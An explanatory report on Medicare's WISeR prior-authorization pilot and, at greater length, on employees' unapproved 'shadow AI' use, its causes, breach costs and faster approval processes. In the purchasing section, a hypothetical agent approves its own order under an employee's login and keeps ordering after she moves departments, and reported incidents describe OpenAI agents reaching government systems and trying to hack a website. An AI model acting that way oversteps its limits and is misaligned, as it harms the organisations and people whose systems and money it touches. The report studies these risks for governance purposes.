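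The concern about waste is well founded for at least one treatment, skin substitutes. Medicare spending on them rose from $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026). Government investigators had found unusual billing and several cases of fraud. Skin substitutes made up 83% of spending on all the treatments in the pilot.

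However, most of that increase came from higher prices, which reviewing individual requests cannot lower. In January, CMS separately cut the price nationwide, and it expects this to reduce spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90% in 2026. Few of the pilot's requests may concern skin substitutes. In Washington state, they account for less than 1% of requests, according to Democrats on the Senate Finance Committee (2026). In 2024, 86% of patients nationwide who received one of the pilot's treatments had one for back, neck or joint pain. Spending on all the pilot's treatments except skin substitutes had grown by only 6.6% in five years. Most patients who now have to wait are therefore waiting for treatments other than the one with the strongest evidence of waste.

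KFF expects the pilot's impact in its first year to be modest. About 207,500 people in the six states received one of these treatments in 2024, out of 6.4 million with traditional Medicare. CMS has also postponed including two of the planned treatments in the pilot, one of which is deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and tremor. But a June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained lists possible additions such as cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances. A three-week delay in these services would do much more harm than it does for most injections.

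### Attempts in Congress to end it

In May 2026, GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. GAO considered the health department's announcement a rule because it imposed new requirements on doctors and could affect whether their claims were paid. The department had called it guidance. According to Hanson, GAO also found that the announcement "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies. CMS says licensed clinicians make the final decision on refusals, but those clinicians work on the companies' behalf.

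GAO's conclusion did not stop the pilot, but it gave opponents a faster way to seek repeal. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up the repeal. The vote followed party lines (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). But some Republicans also oppose the pilot. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would bar federal money for WISeR or any similar scheme in traditional Medicare.

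That bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running. The law expires on 11 December 2026, so the next spending bill could include the ban. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January. EFF's lawsuit seeks records of the pilot and would not end it.

### Finding out whether the refusals were right

In June, House Democrats asked CMS for each state's approval, refusal, dismissal and appeal rates and its waiting times, according to a letter published by Rep. DelBene's office (2026). These figures would show how requests were moving through the queue and whether some companies refused requests far more often than others, but not whether the decisions were correct.

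Suppose two companies each receive 1,000 requests, of which 200 are for treatments that fail Medicare's rules. Both finally refuse 160 requests, so both have the 84% approval rate reported for Texas:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable requests refused | 150 | 40 |
| Suitable requests refused | 10 | 120 |
| Unsuitable requests approved | 50 | 160 |
| Suitable requests approved | 790 | 680 |

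Company A stops three quarters of the unsuitable treatments and wrongly refuses about 1% of the suitable ones. Company B stops a fifth of the unsuitable treatments and wrongly refuses 15% of the suitable ones. CMS could not distinguish the two companies by approval rates or total refusals alone. If the procedures cost the same and no refusal was reversed, it would also pay the companies equally before any adjustment for quality.

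Successful appeals would reveal some of Company B's mistakes, but only among patients who went ahead with treatment and then contested the bill. A better test is to have independent doctors re-examine a random sample of requests without knowing what the company decided. If they found 40 of 400 sampled refusals wrong, the true share of wrong refusals would probably be between 7% and 13%. They would also need to sample approvals, which no clinician had to read the first time.

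CMS already audits whether the companies' decisions follow its coverage rules, and publishing the results for each company would answer much of the question. But the rules themselves may exclude some patients who would benefit. Researchers could detect that only by following patients after a refusal and comparing their pain, mobility and later treatment with those of similar patients in states without the pilot.

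## Why do teams use AI that nobody has approved?

Employees seem to use unapproved AI mainly because they can get it in minutes, it saves them time, and it often suits them better than the tool their employer provides. Slow approval probably prolongs unapproved use, but nobody appears to have measured how much of it would stop if central offices decided faster. In recent surveys, between a fifth and two thirds of employees reported some form of unapproved use. The range is wide largely because the surveys counted different things.

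### How common is it?

Most figures on unapproved AI use come from companies that sell security or IT products, which have a reason to publish high ones. BlackFog (2026), which sells software to stop data leaving a company, commissioned a survey in November 2025 of 1,000 people in the UK and 1,000 in the US, all at companies with more than 500 employees. It found that 49% said they used AI tools at work that their employer had not approved.

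The computer maker Lenovo, which also sells managed devices and security services, surveyed 6,000 full-time employees in 12 countries in December 2025 and January 2026. They worked for organisations with at least 1,000 employees. HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reports that between a fifth and a third used AI without oversight from IT teams.

In a survey of 1,250 office staff, 66% said they had used AI at work although they believed company policy did not permit it (Janke, 2026, *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization*). PagerDuty, which sells software for running IT operations, commissioned the survey, conducted between 9 and 20 April 2026. The respondents worked outside IT in Australia, Japan, the UK and the US, for companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million.

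Two other surveys, both from 2025, help show the range. The password manager company 1Password found that 27% of 5,200 office workers had used unapproved AI tools, according to Particle.news' *Shadow AI Becomes Second-Largest Shadow IT Risk at Work, New Report Finds*. Canale and Soulis cite a global study of 48,000 people in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies.

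The announcements paraphrase the survey questions, but even the paraphrases differ considerably:

| Survey | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1Password | Having used unapproved AI tools | 27% |
| Lenovo | Using AI outside the oversight of IT | 20–33% |
| Global study of 48,000 people | Using AI in ways that break the organisation's policies | 44% |
| BlackFog | Using AI tools at work that the employer has not approved | 49% |
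| PagerDuty | Having used AI at work while believing that policy did not permit it | 66% |

PagerDuty's figure could include someone who tried a chatbot once, two years ago. It also depends on what people believe the policy is, and some may be wrong. The study of 48,000 people could count an employee who breaks the rules by pasting payroll records into an approved chatbot. If a company has never decided which tools it allows, one employee might call every tool unapproved, while another who uses the same tools might think there is no rule to break.

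The meaning of a percentage also depends on the group it describes. Janke describes the 66% once as a share of office professionals and once as a share of workers who have used AI. If the second description is correct and, for example, 90% of staff had used AI, only 59% of all staff would have broken the rule. Canale and Soulis cite a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 78% of AI users brought their own AI tools to work. Since 75% of knowledge workers used generative AI at work, that is about 59% of knowledge workers, and some of their employers may have allowed it.

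People may also hide their use of AI. In the study of 48,000 people, 61% said they had avoided revealing when they used it. An anonymous survey reduces this problem but probably does not remove it, so the true figures could be higher than reported.

Figures for companies are higher still, because one employee using unapproved AI is enough for the whole company to be counted. Vanta, which sells compliance software, found unapproved AI tools with access to company data at 70% of companies, according to KRDO, a US news site. If only 1% of employees used such a tool, independently of one another, about 70% of companies with 120 employees would have at least one user. Vanta's figure is therefore of very little use for estimating how many people use unapproved AI.

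A fair reading of this evidence is that a fifth to a half of employees in large organisations currently use unapproved AI. That range is too wide for a city to plan with, so the city would do better to survey its own staff anonymously, asking about specific tools and a set period such as the last month.

### Counting approved use as shadow AI

The *2026 DBIR* (2026), the annual report on data breaches from the telecoms company Verizon, found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on company devices, up from 15% a year earlier. "Regularly" means at least once every 15 days, and the 45% explicitly includes authorised use. But the summary of Verizon's own press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), wrongly says that employees' use of unapproved "shadow AI" had tripled to 45%.

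More relevantly, 67% of AI users on company devices used accounts that did not belong to the company, down from 72%. If the same shares hold among regular users, about 30% of employees (0.45 × 0.67) regularly used AI this way, compared with about 11% a year before. The share of employees doing so therefore nearly tripled, even though the share of AI users doing so fell slightly. This only approximates shadow AI, because some employers let staff use public chatbots through personal accounts, and the figures exclude AI use on personal phones.

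Lenovo's announcement has a similar problem. Its title is *70% of Enterprise AI is Uncontrolled*, but the text says that more than 70% of employees use AI every week and up to a third operate beyond IT oversight. The 70% in the title appears to be the share of employees who use AI weekly, many of whom use tools their employer chose and pays for.

### What a team gains by not waiting

A team that wants a tool can compare the cost of waiting with the risk of using it early. Starting without approval pays when:

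b × w > q × F

Here b is the weekly benefit, w the weeks of delay, q the chance of discovery and F the penalty.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the city's five purchasing officers want an AI tool that compares suppliers' quotations, and the central office takes 12 weeks to approve it. If the tool would save each officer five hours a week, each loses 60 hours by waiting, and the team loses 300. If an officer who uses the tool before approval has a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be as bad as losing 600 hours, or 15 working weeks, to deter them. If approval took two weeks, a penalty equivalent to losing 100 hours would be enough.

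This comparison overstates how well faster approval would deter early use, because it treats the chance of discovery as fixed. In practice, someone who uses a tool for longer is more likely to be caught. If the chance is 2% each week, it comes to about 4% over two weeks and 22% over 12. The penalty needed to deter an officer is then about 250 hours for a two-week wait and 280 hours for a 12-week wait. Faster approval would still cut the unapproved use from 12 weeks to two, but it would hardly change whether an officer gains by starting early.

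The formula also assumes that the central office will eventually say yes. An officer who expects a refusal has a strong reason not to ask, because if she asked and then obeyed, she would lose the benefit for good. In PagerDuty's survey, 39% of people preferred to use AI without telling anyone rather than disclose it and risk hearing that it was not allowed. Faster decisions might not persuade these people to disclose their use if they think the answer will be no.

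Officers can also have a reason to keep using an unapproved tool after the central office approves a different one. If the approved tool saves each officer four hours a week and the unapproved one saves five, each can gain an hour a week by staying with the unapproved tool.

Evidence on penalties is mixed. In PagerDuty's survey, 48% of employees who had used AI outside company policy faced formal consequences, such as a warning or disciplinary action. At that rate, a penalty as bad as losing 125 hours would cancel out the officer's 60-hour gain, but a warning may be much less serious than that. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found that several of the Australian infrastructure organisations they studied treated incidents as opportunities for training rather than discipline.

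Warnings do not always work either. *Investigating Shadow IT Use and Adoption in Educational Institutions* (Kelso, Soneji and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of 375 current or former US teachers and lecturers, all of whom had used software that their institution did not provide. Of the 107 who had received a formal warning, only 33 changed what they did. Fewer than a third of all respondents knew of any policy on such software, so most could not have been weighing the penalty for breaking one.

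The calculation also leaves out harm to anyone else. If an officer's chatbot leaks a supplier's prices, the city and the supplier bear most of the loss, so a choice that makes sense for the officer may be a bad one for the city.

### Is slow approval a cause?

In BlackFog's survey, 63% thought it acceptable to use AI tools without IT oversight if the company provided no approved option. This suggests that many people would feel justified in not waiting for approval, but it does not prove that delay causes unapproved use, because the question asked for people's opinions rather than what they had done. A company may also lack an approved option for reasons other than delay, such as having refused a request, being unwilling to pay, or never having received a request.

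BlackFog also found that 60% considered unapproved tools worth the security risk if they helped people work faster or meet deadlines. This finding concerns the speed of the work, not the speed of approval, and people could feel the same way even if a central office answered every request overnight. KRDO's article on Vanta's data says that many employees skip approval when it is too slow, but the data is a count of the tools on Vanta's customers' systems, which cannot show why people adopted them.

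Interviews provide more direct evidence. Participants in the study by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues said that staff kept using unapproved tools because approved ones were delayed. Some organisations tolerated this in the meantime. One participant expected to block a public tool only after staff had received a corporate version, and another planned to end people's own subscriptions "once we get Copilot in" (Microsoft's AI assistant).

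The security review was only one source of these delays. Some of the organisations set budgets in four- or five-year cycles to fit their regulators' timetable, so a tool that appeared in the second year might have no funding until the next cycle. Another participant said the approved tool cost money and "that's the issue here". Cutting a central office's review from 12 weeks to one would not solve either problem.

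The same interviews contain evidence against delay as the main cause. Many employees were using public chatbots before their organisation had a policy or an approved tool, and they continued after one arrived. If an employee started using ChatGPT in January and the team first requested an AI tool in June, the wait after June cannot explain why the employee started, though it could help explain why the employee was still using ChatGPT in September.

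The senior staff who gave these accounts may have known more about budgets than about why individual engineers used chatbots, but they had little reason to exaggerate their own organisation's delays.

Research on older technology supports the idea that delays contribute to unapproved use. Canale and Soulis cite a review of 107 studies of shadow IT, which found that departments often need tools faster than the central IT staff can supply them. A department waiting for a database in 2010 had much the same problem as one waiting for an AI agent now. But a public chatbot needs no installation and is often free, so employees can start using one before anyone thinks to ask the IT staff.

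The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from network traffic. The security company Netskope measured its customers' use of AI services for the 2026 edition of its *Cloud and Threat Report*:

| Share of AI users who used | A year earlier | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal AI accounts | 78% | 47% |
| Accounts managed by their organisation | 25% | 62% |
| Both | 4% | 9% |

The share of AI users with personal accounts fell as companies introduced their own, which is consistent with many people switching when they get an approved tool. But the number of AI users in the average organisation tripled over the same period. If an organisation went from 100 users to 300, the number with personal accounts would have risen from 78 to 141. Approved accounts may have kept that number from rising further, but they did not eliminate personal use.

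The figures also cannot isolate the effect of approved accounts. Nine in ten of the organisations blocked at least some AI services, and many of the new users may have started with a company account and never had a personal one. The figures only compare having an approved tool with not having one, so they do not show whether people who waited two weeks behaved differently from people who waited 12.

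No published study appears to have matched measured approval times for AI tools with records of unapproved use. A large organisation could do this fairly easily, since the central office has the date of each request and decision, and network records show when staff first used a tool. Delay would be a likely cause of unapproved use if that use rose steadily during the wait, but not if most of it began before the request. The central office could also decide a random half of its low-risk requests within a week, leave the rest to wait the normal time, and compare unapproved use between the two groups.

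### Causes that act on individuals

Many people with an approved AI tool also use others. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, surveyed 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries in the first quarter of the year. ITPro's *Upskill your staff in AI or expect them to quit, says Gartner* quotes Gartner analyst Diana Sanchez as saying that 88% of employees with access to their employer's AI also used personal AI tools for business tasks, often to save time. Some employers may permit this. But if the figure is even roughly right, the lack of an approved tool cannot fully explain why people use unapproved ones, because these employees already have one.

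Another possible explanation is that outside tools are better, or at least easier to use. In a 2026 survey by the office equipment company Ricoh, 45% of workers used unapproved AI tools at least monthly to get work done quickly, and 53% gave the extra work and friction of approved tools as the reason, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Why do employees keep turning to shadow AI?* (2026). Emmanuelle Vaast, dean of McGill University's management faculty, told the magazine that organisations usually leave approval to IT staff, who focus on security and cannot always anticipate what employees need. A central office could therefore approve tools quickly and still choose ones that people avoid.

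Sometimes the approved tool can do more than people realise. At one of the Australian organisations, staff who said they preferred ChatGPT or Claude learned that they could switch on some of the same models inside Copilot. This is a problem of training rather than approval, and it seems to be common. In Lenovo's survey, reported by HCAMag, 31% of AI users said their employer provided no AI training, and 22% said it provided no AI tools. Of those who got training, 42% said it was not effective.

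None of this shows that training reduces unapproved use. People who learn to use AI well may look for a stronger tool than their employer's. The city could test this by training some branches before others and comparing which accounts their staff use.

Habit is a strong explanation for how people start using unapproved AI. In PagerDuty's survey, 89% of employees who used AI for their jobs had first used it outside work. A branch manager who plans her holidays with a chatbot can ask it for a supplier comparison the next morning without thinking of it as a new system, so she may never decide not to apply for approval.

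Unclear rules make that more likely. In the same survey, 29% said they would hide their AI use because they were unsure whether it was permitted. But 86% believed their company had a formal AI policy, so many may know a policy exists without knowing what it says about their own work. Kelso and colleagues found inconsistency even among the 21 school and university IT administrators they surveyed. Only three said their institution clearly prohibited outside software, 13 said it decided case by case, and seven had recommended such software to teachers themselves. The sample is too small to represent US education, but a teacher at one of those seven institutions could reasonably take an administrator's recommendation as permission.

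Sixty-two of the teachers and lecturers kept using software they did not trust, either because they depended on it or because they saw no alternative. An approved replacement would probably help them more than another warning.

### Causes that act on whole teams

All these surveys asked individuals about themselves, so they don't measure how often a team decides together to use an unapproved tool. The results would be the same whether five purchasing officers each used a chatbot privately or their manager had told all five to use it. A shared decision is more serious for the central office, because the team may have built its work around the tool and will find it harder to stop.

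Colleagues can influence one another to use unapproved tools even when the team has made no decision to use them. *It's not approved, but many, like myself, ignore the rule* (2025) summarises earlier research on companies, which found that employees' motivation to use shadow IT was affected by workplace culture, colleagues' influence and acceptance by people who did not use the tools themselves. Another study it cites identified distrust of IT staff as a reason for using shadow IT. Distrust could begin with one person's bad experience and spread through the team, so that even people who have never made a request expect a slow or unhelpful answer.

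Managers can add pressure through deadlines, even without mentioning AI. If an officer has to compare twice as many quotations by Friday and only a chatbot makes that possible, the deadline may be enough to lead the officer to use one. In BlackFog's survey, 21% thought their employer would "turn a blind eye" to unapproved tools as long as the work was finished on time. A team that expects this would treat the rule against such tools as applying only when work is late or something goes wrong.

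Executives appear more willing than junior staff to put speed first. According to BlackFog, 69% of presidents and top executives believed that speed outweighs privacy or security, compared with 37% of administrative staff. These figures measure attitudes and do not show that executives pressed anyone to break a rule. In PagerDuty's survey, 81% of respondents believed their company applied its AI rules differently to leaders. Several participants interviewed by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues described workplaces where staff seemed to take executives' enthusiasm for AI as permission to experiment before any rules were in place.

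AI can also reach a team without anybody choosing it. Participants in the same study said that software suppliers were switching on AI features in products the organisation had already approved. If the city's document system gained a "summarise" button, an officer who clicked it would be using an approved product on files she was allowed to open, but nobody would have checked where the text of those files went. Faster approval would not prevent this, because nobody would have requested the feature. The central office would have to check suppliers' updates instead.

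Slow approval probably matters most for team tools that need money, shared logins or connections to other systems. One person can open a free chatbot on a phone in a minute, but five officers who want an agent linked to the purchasing system would normally need a budget and an administrator's help. These requirements don't always prevent unapproved use, however. About half of BlackFog's respondents admitted connecting AI tools to other work systems without approval, and administrators at some of the Australian organisations could install anything and did not always ask first.

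A few participants in that study described employees who had built their own systems for searching internal documents with a language model. Central staff learned of these systems only when the builders wanted to share them more widely. By then the systems worked and people were using them, so the central office had to decide whether to take them away.

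## What can go wrong when AI is used outside central control?

An unapproved chatbot can leak confidential data, introduce errors into people's work and leave the organisation with no record of either. An unapproved agent can also change records, send messages and spend money in an employee's name. But approved tools also leak data and make mistakes. The best-known cost estimates do not measure how much of the harm comes from the lack of approval.

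### An unapproved chatbot

Suppose the branch manager pastes three suppliers' confidential quotations into a free chatbot and asks which is the best buy. The prices are now on the servers of a company that has no contract with the city. Some chatbot services use such text to train later models. The city may have no right to demand that the text be deleted, and the conversation stays in the manager's personal account if she leaves. Often no harm follows, because storing the text on a server does not publish it, but the city can no longer be sure of keeping its promise of confidentiality.

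Employees do enter sensitive material into AI tools. TechIntelPro reports that in BlackFog's survey of 2,000 employees, 33% had shared research or data sets through unapproved tools, 27% had shared employee data, and 23% had shared financial or sales data. In 2023, Samsung engineers gave ChatGPT proprietary source code while looking for help with it, according to Workday's *Turn Shadow AI Into Your Company’s Biggest Asset*.

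The chatbot may also get the comparison wrong, for example by leaving out one supplier's delivery charge. The head of the library service sees a tidy table with the manager's name on it and assumes the manager did the sums. An approved chatbot could make the same mistake, but the city could have tested it on old quotations and told reviewers which tables to check.

If a losing supplier later sues, the city's lawyers may need the conversation as evidence. They would normally issue a legal hold, an instruction to preserve everything relevant to the case. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) points out that a legal hold cannot cover a system nobody knows about.

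### A shadow agent in the purchasing system

Suppose the manager sets up an agent to keep the branch's laptops up to date. It asks for access to her email, the inventory and the purchasing system, and she clicks "Allow". *Shadow AI is already inside your company* (Adebayo, 2026) observes that this click can take the place of a procurement meeting and a security review. The agent finds a laptop past its replacement date and orders a new one for $1,200.

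When an AI agent uses an employee's login, an investigator may later be unable to tell whether the employee or the agent placed an order. An employee who didn't place the order would struggle to prove it. A dishonest employee could also place an order and blame the agent.

The manager stands in for the head of service for two weeks, during which her login can approve orders of up to $5,000. City policy forbids her to approve her own requests, but suppose the purchasing system does not enforce the rule. The agent finds its order waiting for approval and approves it, because its task is to get the laptop replaced. Nobody intended fraud, but the record looks the same as if she had bought herself a laptop.

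No one else reviews the order. The manager could, but she set up the agent to avoid thinking about laptops. The agent also reads her email, so a thief posing as the supplier could send it a false invoice or ask it for a list of the branch's equipment. If the agent replies from her address, a real supplier may take the reply as the city's promise to pay.

Then she moves to the parks department. She keeps her account, and if nobody removes her old permissions, the agent can go on ordering laptops for a branch she no longer runs. Adebayo calls agents "orphaned" when they keep running after their creators are no longer involved. If she had resigned, the city would probably have closed her account and cut off the agent, so a transfer can be riskier than a resignation. When an unexpected invoice arrives, accounts staff may not know there is a program to switch off.

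There is more evidence that organisations lack control over such agents than that the agents have done harm. *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a second BlackFog survey, in which 56% of 400 security decision-makers at large UK and US companies said that agents acting for employees fell outside their existing controls. *Unmanaged AI poses new 'shadow agent' crisis* (Gibson, 2026) reports a finding by the software company Veeam that 67% of organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had employees creating autonomous AI workflows that IT could not fully track. BlackFog and Veeam both sell data protection. Some of the workflows Veeam describes may have been approved, so the 67% may include organisations without shadow agents.

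### Incidents from 2025 and 2026

In one of the clearest public cases, a contractor working for the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority, an Australian state agency, uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT without authorisation in March 2025. It had more than 12,000 rows of information about people in a housing programme for flood victims. In October the agency told the public that the breach could affect up to 3,000 people and that it had no evidence the information had become public. The people in the spreadsheet had no say in which tools the contractor used, and they went about seven months without a public warning.

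The best-publicised incidents with agents involved a developer's own agents rather than shadow AI, so they provide little evidence about employees who skip approval. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure in September 2026 that its agents had accessed data at the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and had tried to hack an Education Department website. An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian health department website. *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was extremely concerned, and that the company had taken too long to reveal the breach. These incidents show that an agent can reach systems its operator never meant it to touch, even when the operator is an expert.

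Companies rarely publish what a shadow AI incident cost them or how they found it, so most of what is known comes from surveys. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, organisations' own security teams and tools found 57% of the breaches involving shadow AI, compared with 50% of all breaches. Attackers revealed 12%, compared with 19% overall. Breaches involving shadow AI took an average of 247 days to find and contain, six days longer than the overall average. They were therefore not much harder to discover than other breaches, although the figures leave out unnoticed breaches.

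### What IBM's $670,000 measures

IBM's 2025 report is the source of the widely repeated claim that shadow AI adds $670,000 to the cost of a data breach. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed 3,470 people at 600 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Breaches cost an average of $4.74 million at organisations with a high level of shadow AI, and $4.07 million at those with little or none. The $670,000 is the difference between these two averages, which include breaches that had nothing to do with AI.

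Many accounts, including one by the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive, mistake the figure for the extra cost of a breach caused by shadow AI. The mistake is understandable because IBM's own summary conflates the two. The report separately puts the cost of breaches that involved a shadow AI incident at $4.63 million, about $200,000 (4%) more than the $4.44 million average. VentureBeat (2025) incorrectly gave the difference as nearly 16%.

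The average for all breaches includes those with shadow AI, so it is more informative to compare them with the rest. The last two rows below follow by subtraction from the published figures, including the 2026 ones given by Emerging Europe. They assume that the percentages are shares of all the organisations studied:

| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations reporting a shadow AI incident | 20% | 43% |
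| Average cost of a breach with such an incident | $4.63 million | $5.39 million |
| Average cost of all breaches | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |
| Implied average cost of the other breaches | $4.39 million | $4.69 million |
| Difference | $0.24 million | $0.70 million |

The 2026 difference happens to be close to $670,000, but it comes from a different comparison. *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), IBM's announcement of the new report, does not repeat the older figure.

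Neither figure shows that shadow AI caused the extra cost, because the groups may differ in other ways. Country alone could account for the $670,000 difference. In the 2025 study, a breach cost an average of $10.22 million in the US, which implies an average of about $3.73 million elsewhere. If US organisations made up 16% of the group with a lot of shadow AI and 5% of the other group, the average costs would differ by about $700,000 even if shadow AI had no effect. These percentages are only illustrative, but IBM acknowledges that it left organisational characteristics out of its analysis and cannot tell how much they explain.

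Poor security could also lead to both shadow AI and expensive breaches. A company that does not know what software its staff use may also be slow to contain an intruder. Investigators may also search harder after an expensive breach, and so find shadow AI that they would have missed after a cheaper one.

In the 2025 report, IBM also estimated how much each of 30 factors, taken separately, changed the cost of a breach. Shadow AI came with an extra $200,321, less than $7,000 more than the $193,511 for the adoption of AI tools in general. The two factors overlap, since companies that adopt AI tools probably also have more shadow AI, but the similar figures make it hard to argue that the lack of approval causes the extra cost.

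The figures of 20% and 43% come from different samples of organisations, because each year's study uses a new one. Some of the increase may also come from companies that have since started checking for shadow AI incidents, as 11% of organisations in 2025 were unsure whether they had had one. IBM's sample is not statistical, so a margin of error cannot be calculated. It includes only organisations that suffered a breach, so it cannot show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely.

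### One firm in five, or one in eleven

A November 2026 headline said one in five firms had suffered a security incident because of shadow AI. The figure comes from DNSFilter, which sells software for blocking unsafe websites and surveyed 400 IT and cybersecurity professionals in North America. Of those surveyed, 46.1% said an employee had connected an unapproved AI tool to their main work accounts, such as Google Workspace or Microsoft 365.

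Two reports of the survey differ on how many firms said one of these connections had caused an incident. *Companies are spending more on AI governance and getting less control* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the figure as 20.1% of all respondents, which would be about 80 of the 400. *Shadow AI slipping past governance despite bigger budgets* (Tilo, 2026) applies the 20.1% only to firms where an employee had connected a tool, which would be about 37 firms, or one in eleven of the 400. If Pogorelec's version is right, 44% of firms with an unapproved connection had such an incident, which seems high unless "incident" includes minor alerts.

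The respondents may also have missed some incidents, because they could not report problems with AI tools they didn't know were in use. Only 0.5% thought their employees used more than ten AI tools for work, but in DNSFilter's network data 15.2% of organisations connected to more than ten AI vendors. However, the two figures come from different groups, and a visit to a vendor's website isn't necessarily use for work.

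### Approved tools leak too

In BlackFog's survey of security decision-makers, 47% said their organisation had exposed sensitive data through an AI tool. Of these, 77% said a company-approved tool was involved. So about 36% of all respondents had an exposure involving an approved tool, and at most 11% had exposures involving only unapproved ones. BlackFog has a commercial interest in this result because its product controls what data people share, whichever tool they use. In IBM's 2025 report, by contrast, more organisations reported an incident with shadow AI (20%) than with approved AI (13%).

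Neither result shows which kind of tool is safer, because both depend on how much people use each kind. Suppose a company's staff use an approved chatbot 9,000 times, with nine leaks, and unapproved ones 1,000 times, with three leaks. The approved chatbot accounts for 75% of the leaks, close to BlackFog's figure, but its rate is one leak per 1,000 uses, compared with three per 1,000 for the unapproved ones.

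Approving an AI tool often makes less difference than it should. Almost all of BlackFog's respondents had an AI policy, but 35% had no technical means of enforcing their written rules about what employees must not enter. Under such a policy, an officer who pastes payroll records into an approved chatbot may cause as much trouble as one who pastes them into her own chatbot.

### What unapproved use can reveal

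People who use a tool against the rules have usually found something it does well. If five purchasing officers have spent three months comparing quotations with an unapproved chatbot, they know which comparisons it gets right and how much time it saves. A central office would need a pilot project to learn this. Unapproved use can also show where an official tool has failed.

Information about AI use outside central control is valuable only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Employees who expect to be reprimanded will hide their good ideas as well as their dangerous ones. ManageEngine, a company that sells IT management software, argues in APMdigest that IT teams cannot build on benefits that users keep to themselves.

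A chatbot's popularity among officers is a poor guide to its quality, because they may keep using one that saves them time even if its mistakes deny a supplier a fair hearing. DNV's *The Shadow AI Catch-22* predicts that organisations offering simple, safe and approved tools will have fewer incidents than those with the strictest bans. That is plausible, but it is a prediction, and organisations that offer good tools may also have better security for other reasons.

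### How much risk does the lack of approval add?

The risk that approval could remove is the difference in risk between unapproved and approved use of the same tool for the same work. Most published figures instead compare organisations or count incidents with different tools. A better comparison would measure leaks and errors from a tool that staff already use, before and after the organisation approves it.

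Approving a chatbot matters most if it brings both a contract that limits what the provider may do with the data and an account that the city can search and close. If the central office only adds the free version to a list of permitted tools, the quotations still end up on the same servers as before.

For an agent, the largest difference is probably how long a mistake goes on. Suppose the laptop agent places one unnecessary $400 order a week. If the city has approved it and a monthly check catches the pattern after four orders, the loss is $1,600. If nobody knows about the agent until an audit a year later, the loss is $20,800. The extra $19,200 comes from the lack of a check, so an agent that the city approved and then forgot would cost just as much.

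The city can compare the added risk with the benefit. In the earlier example, the five officers gained 300 hours by using a tool during a 12-week wait for approval. At $40 an hour, that is worth $12,000. If the main danger is a leak that would cost $500,000, early use is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a leak by less than 2.4 percentage points. The officers cannot estimate that chance because they do not know what the provider does with the data. The central office could find this out, but only if someone tells it about the tool.

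## How can a central office approve AI quickly and keep control?

A central office can decide faster if it uses written rules to settle common, low-risk requests and sends only the rest to its committee. It also needs to offer staff a good approved tool, because under a ban they still have the same work to do and can use a free chatbot on their phones. The evidence for these measures is limited. The best before-and-after figures come from a company that sells security software, and published approval times are very hard to find.

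### A committee that falls behind

Suppose the city's AI committee receives 20 requests a month and can decide eight. The backlog grows by 12 a month, so 72 requests are waiting after six months. At eight decisions a month, a request submitted then would wait nine months.

The city could write standing rules that approve some requests without the committee:

| Approved by rule each month | Left for the committee | Change in backlog each month | Time to clear 72 requests |
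|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | +12 | Never |
| 12 | 8 | 0 | Never |
| 14 | 6 | −2 | 3 years |
| 16 | 4 | −4 | 18 months |

If 12 requests are approved by rule, the remaining eight still take up all of the committee's time. The backlog stays at 72, and a new request that needs the committee still waits nine months. Approving 14 by rule lets the backlog fall, though very slowly.

The city can speed this up by applying the new rules to the old requests too. If 70% of the backlog fits the rules, about 50 requests leave the queue at once. The other 22 take 11 months to clear, and the wait for a new committee case drops immediately from nine months to less than three.

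Faster decisions may also attract requests from teams that used to avoid the committee. If requests rise from 20 to 28 a month and the rules still settle 70%, slightly more than eight reach the committee, and the backlog grows again. The city should welcome the new requests because they reveal tools it did not know about, but it needs spare capacity to handle them.

Hospital committees in the US have a milder version of the problem. According to Elion's *New Report Finds Health Systems Overwhelmed by AI Demand*, most health systems receive four to six AI proposals a month, but half of them finalise fewer than three decisions. Proposals outnumber decisions by nearly three to two. At that ratio, a committee that receives five proposals a month would have almost 20 waiting after a year, which is about six months' worth of decisions.

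Two thirds of these health systems involve at least 15 people in the work, but more than three quarters have at most two full-time staff to run it. Adding committee members would probably not help much if nobody has time to prepare the cases. Elion sells help with vetting healthcare technology, so it has an interest in describing committees as overwhelmed.

The committee is also only one source of delay. In TechTarget's *Mitigating shadow AI use among clinicians as demand grows*, Sunny Kumar, a doctor and venture capital investor, says that tendering, security clearance and long sales cycles can drag adoption out "for months or years". A city that speeds up its committee should check whether requests now wait for the purchasing department.

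### Deciding once for many requests

Standing approvals work for tools as well as purchases. The city might let staff use a listed chatbot to draft or translate text that contains no personal or confidential data, as long as the chatbot has no connection to other systems and a person checks the result. *Shadow AI Is Exposing the Same Failures Teams Have Ignored For Years* (Arko-Adjei, 2026) recommends distinguishing uses in this way, and contrasts summarising internal meeting notes with uploading sensitive client data.

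Most of the work is drafting the rule and checking a sample of what people do under it. The rule fails when staff misjudge a document. For example, a complaint about a broken library window may seem harmless but include a resident's name, address and medical appointment.

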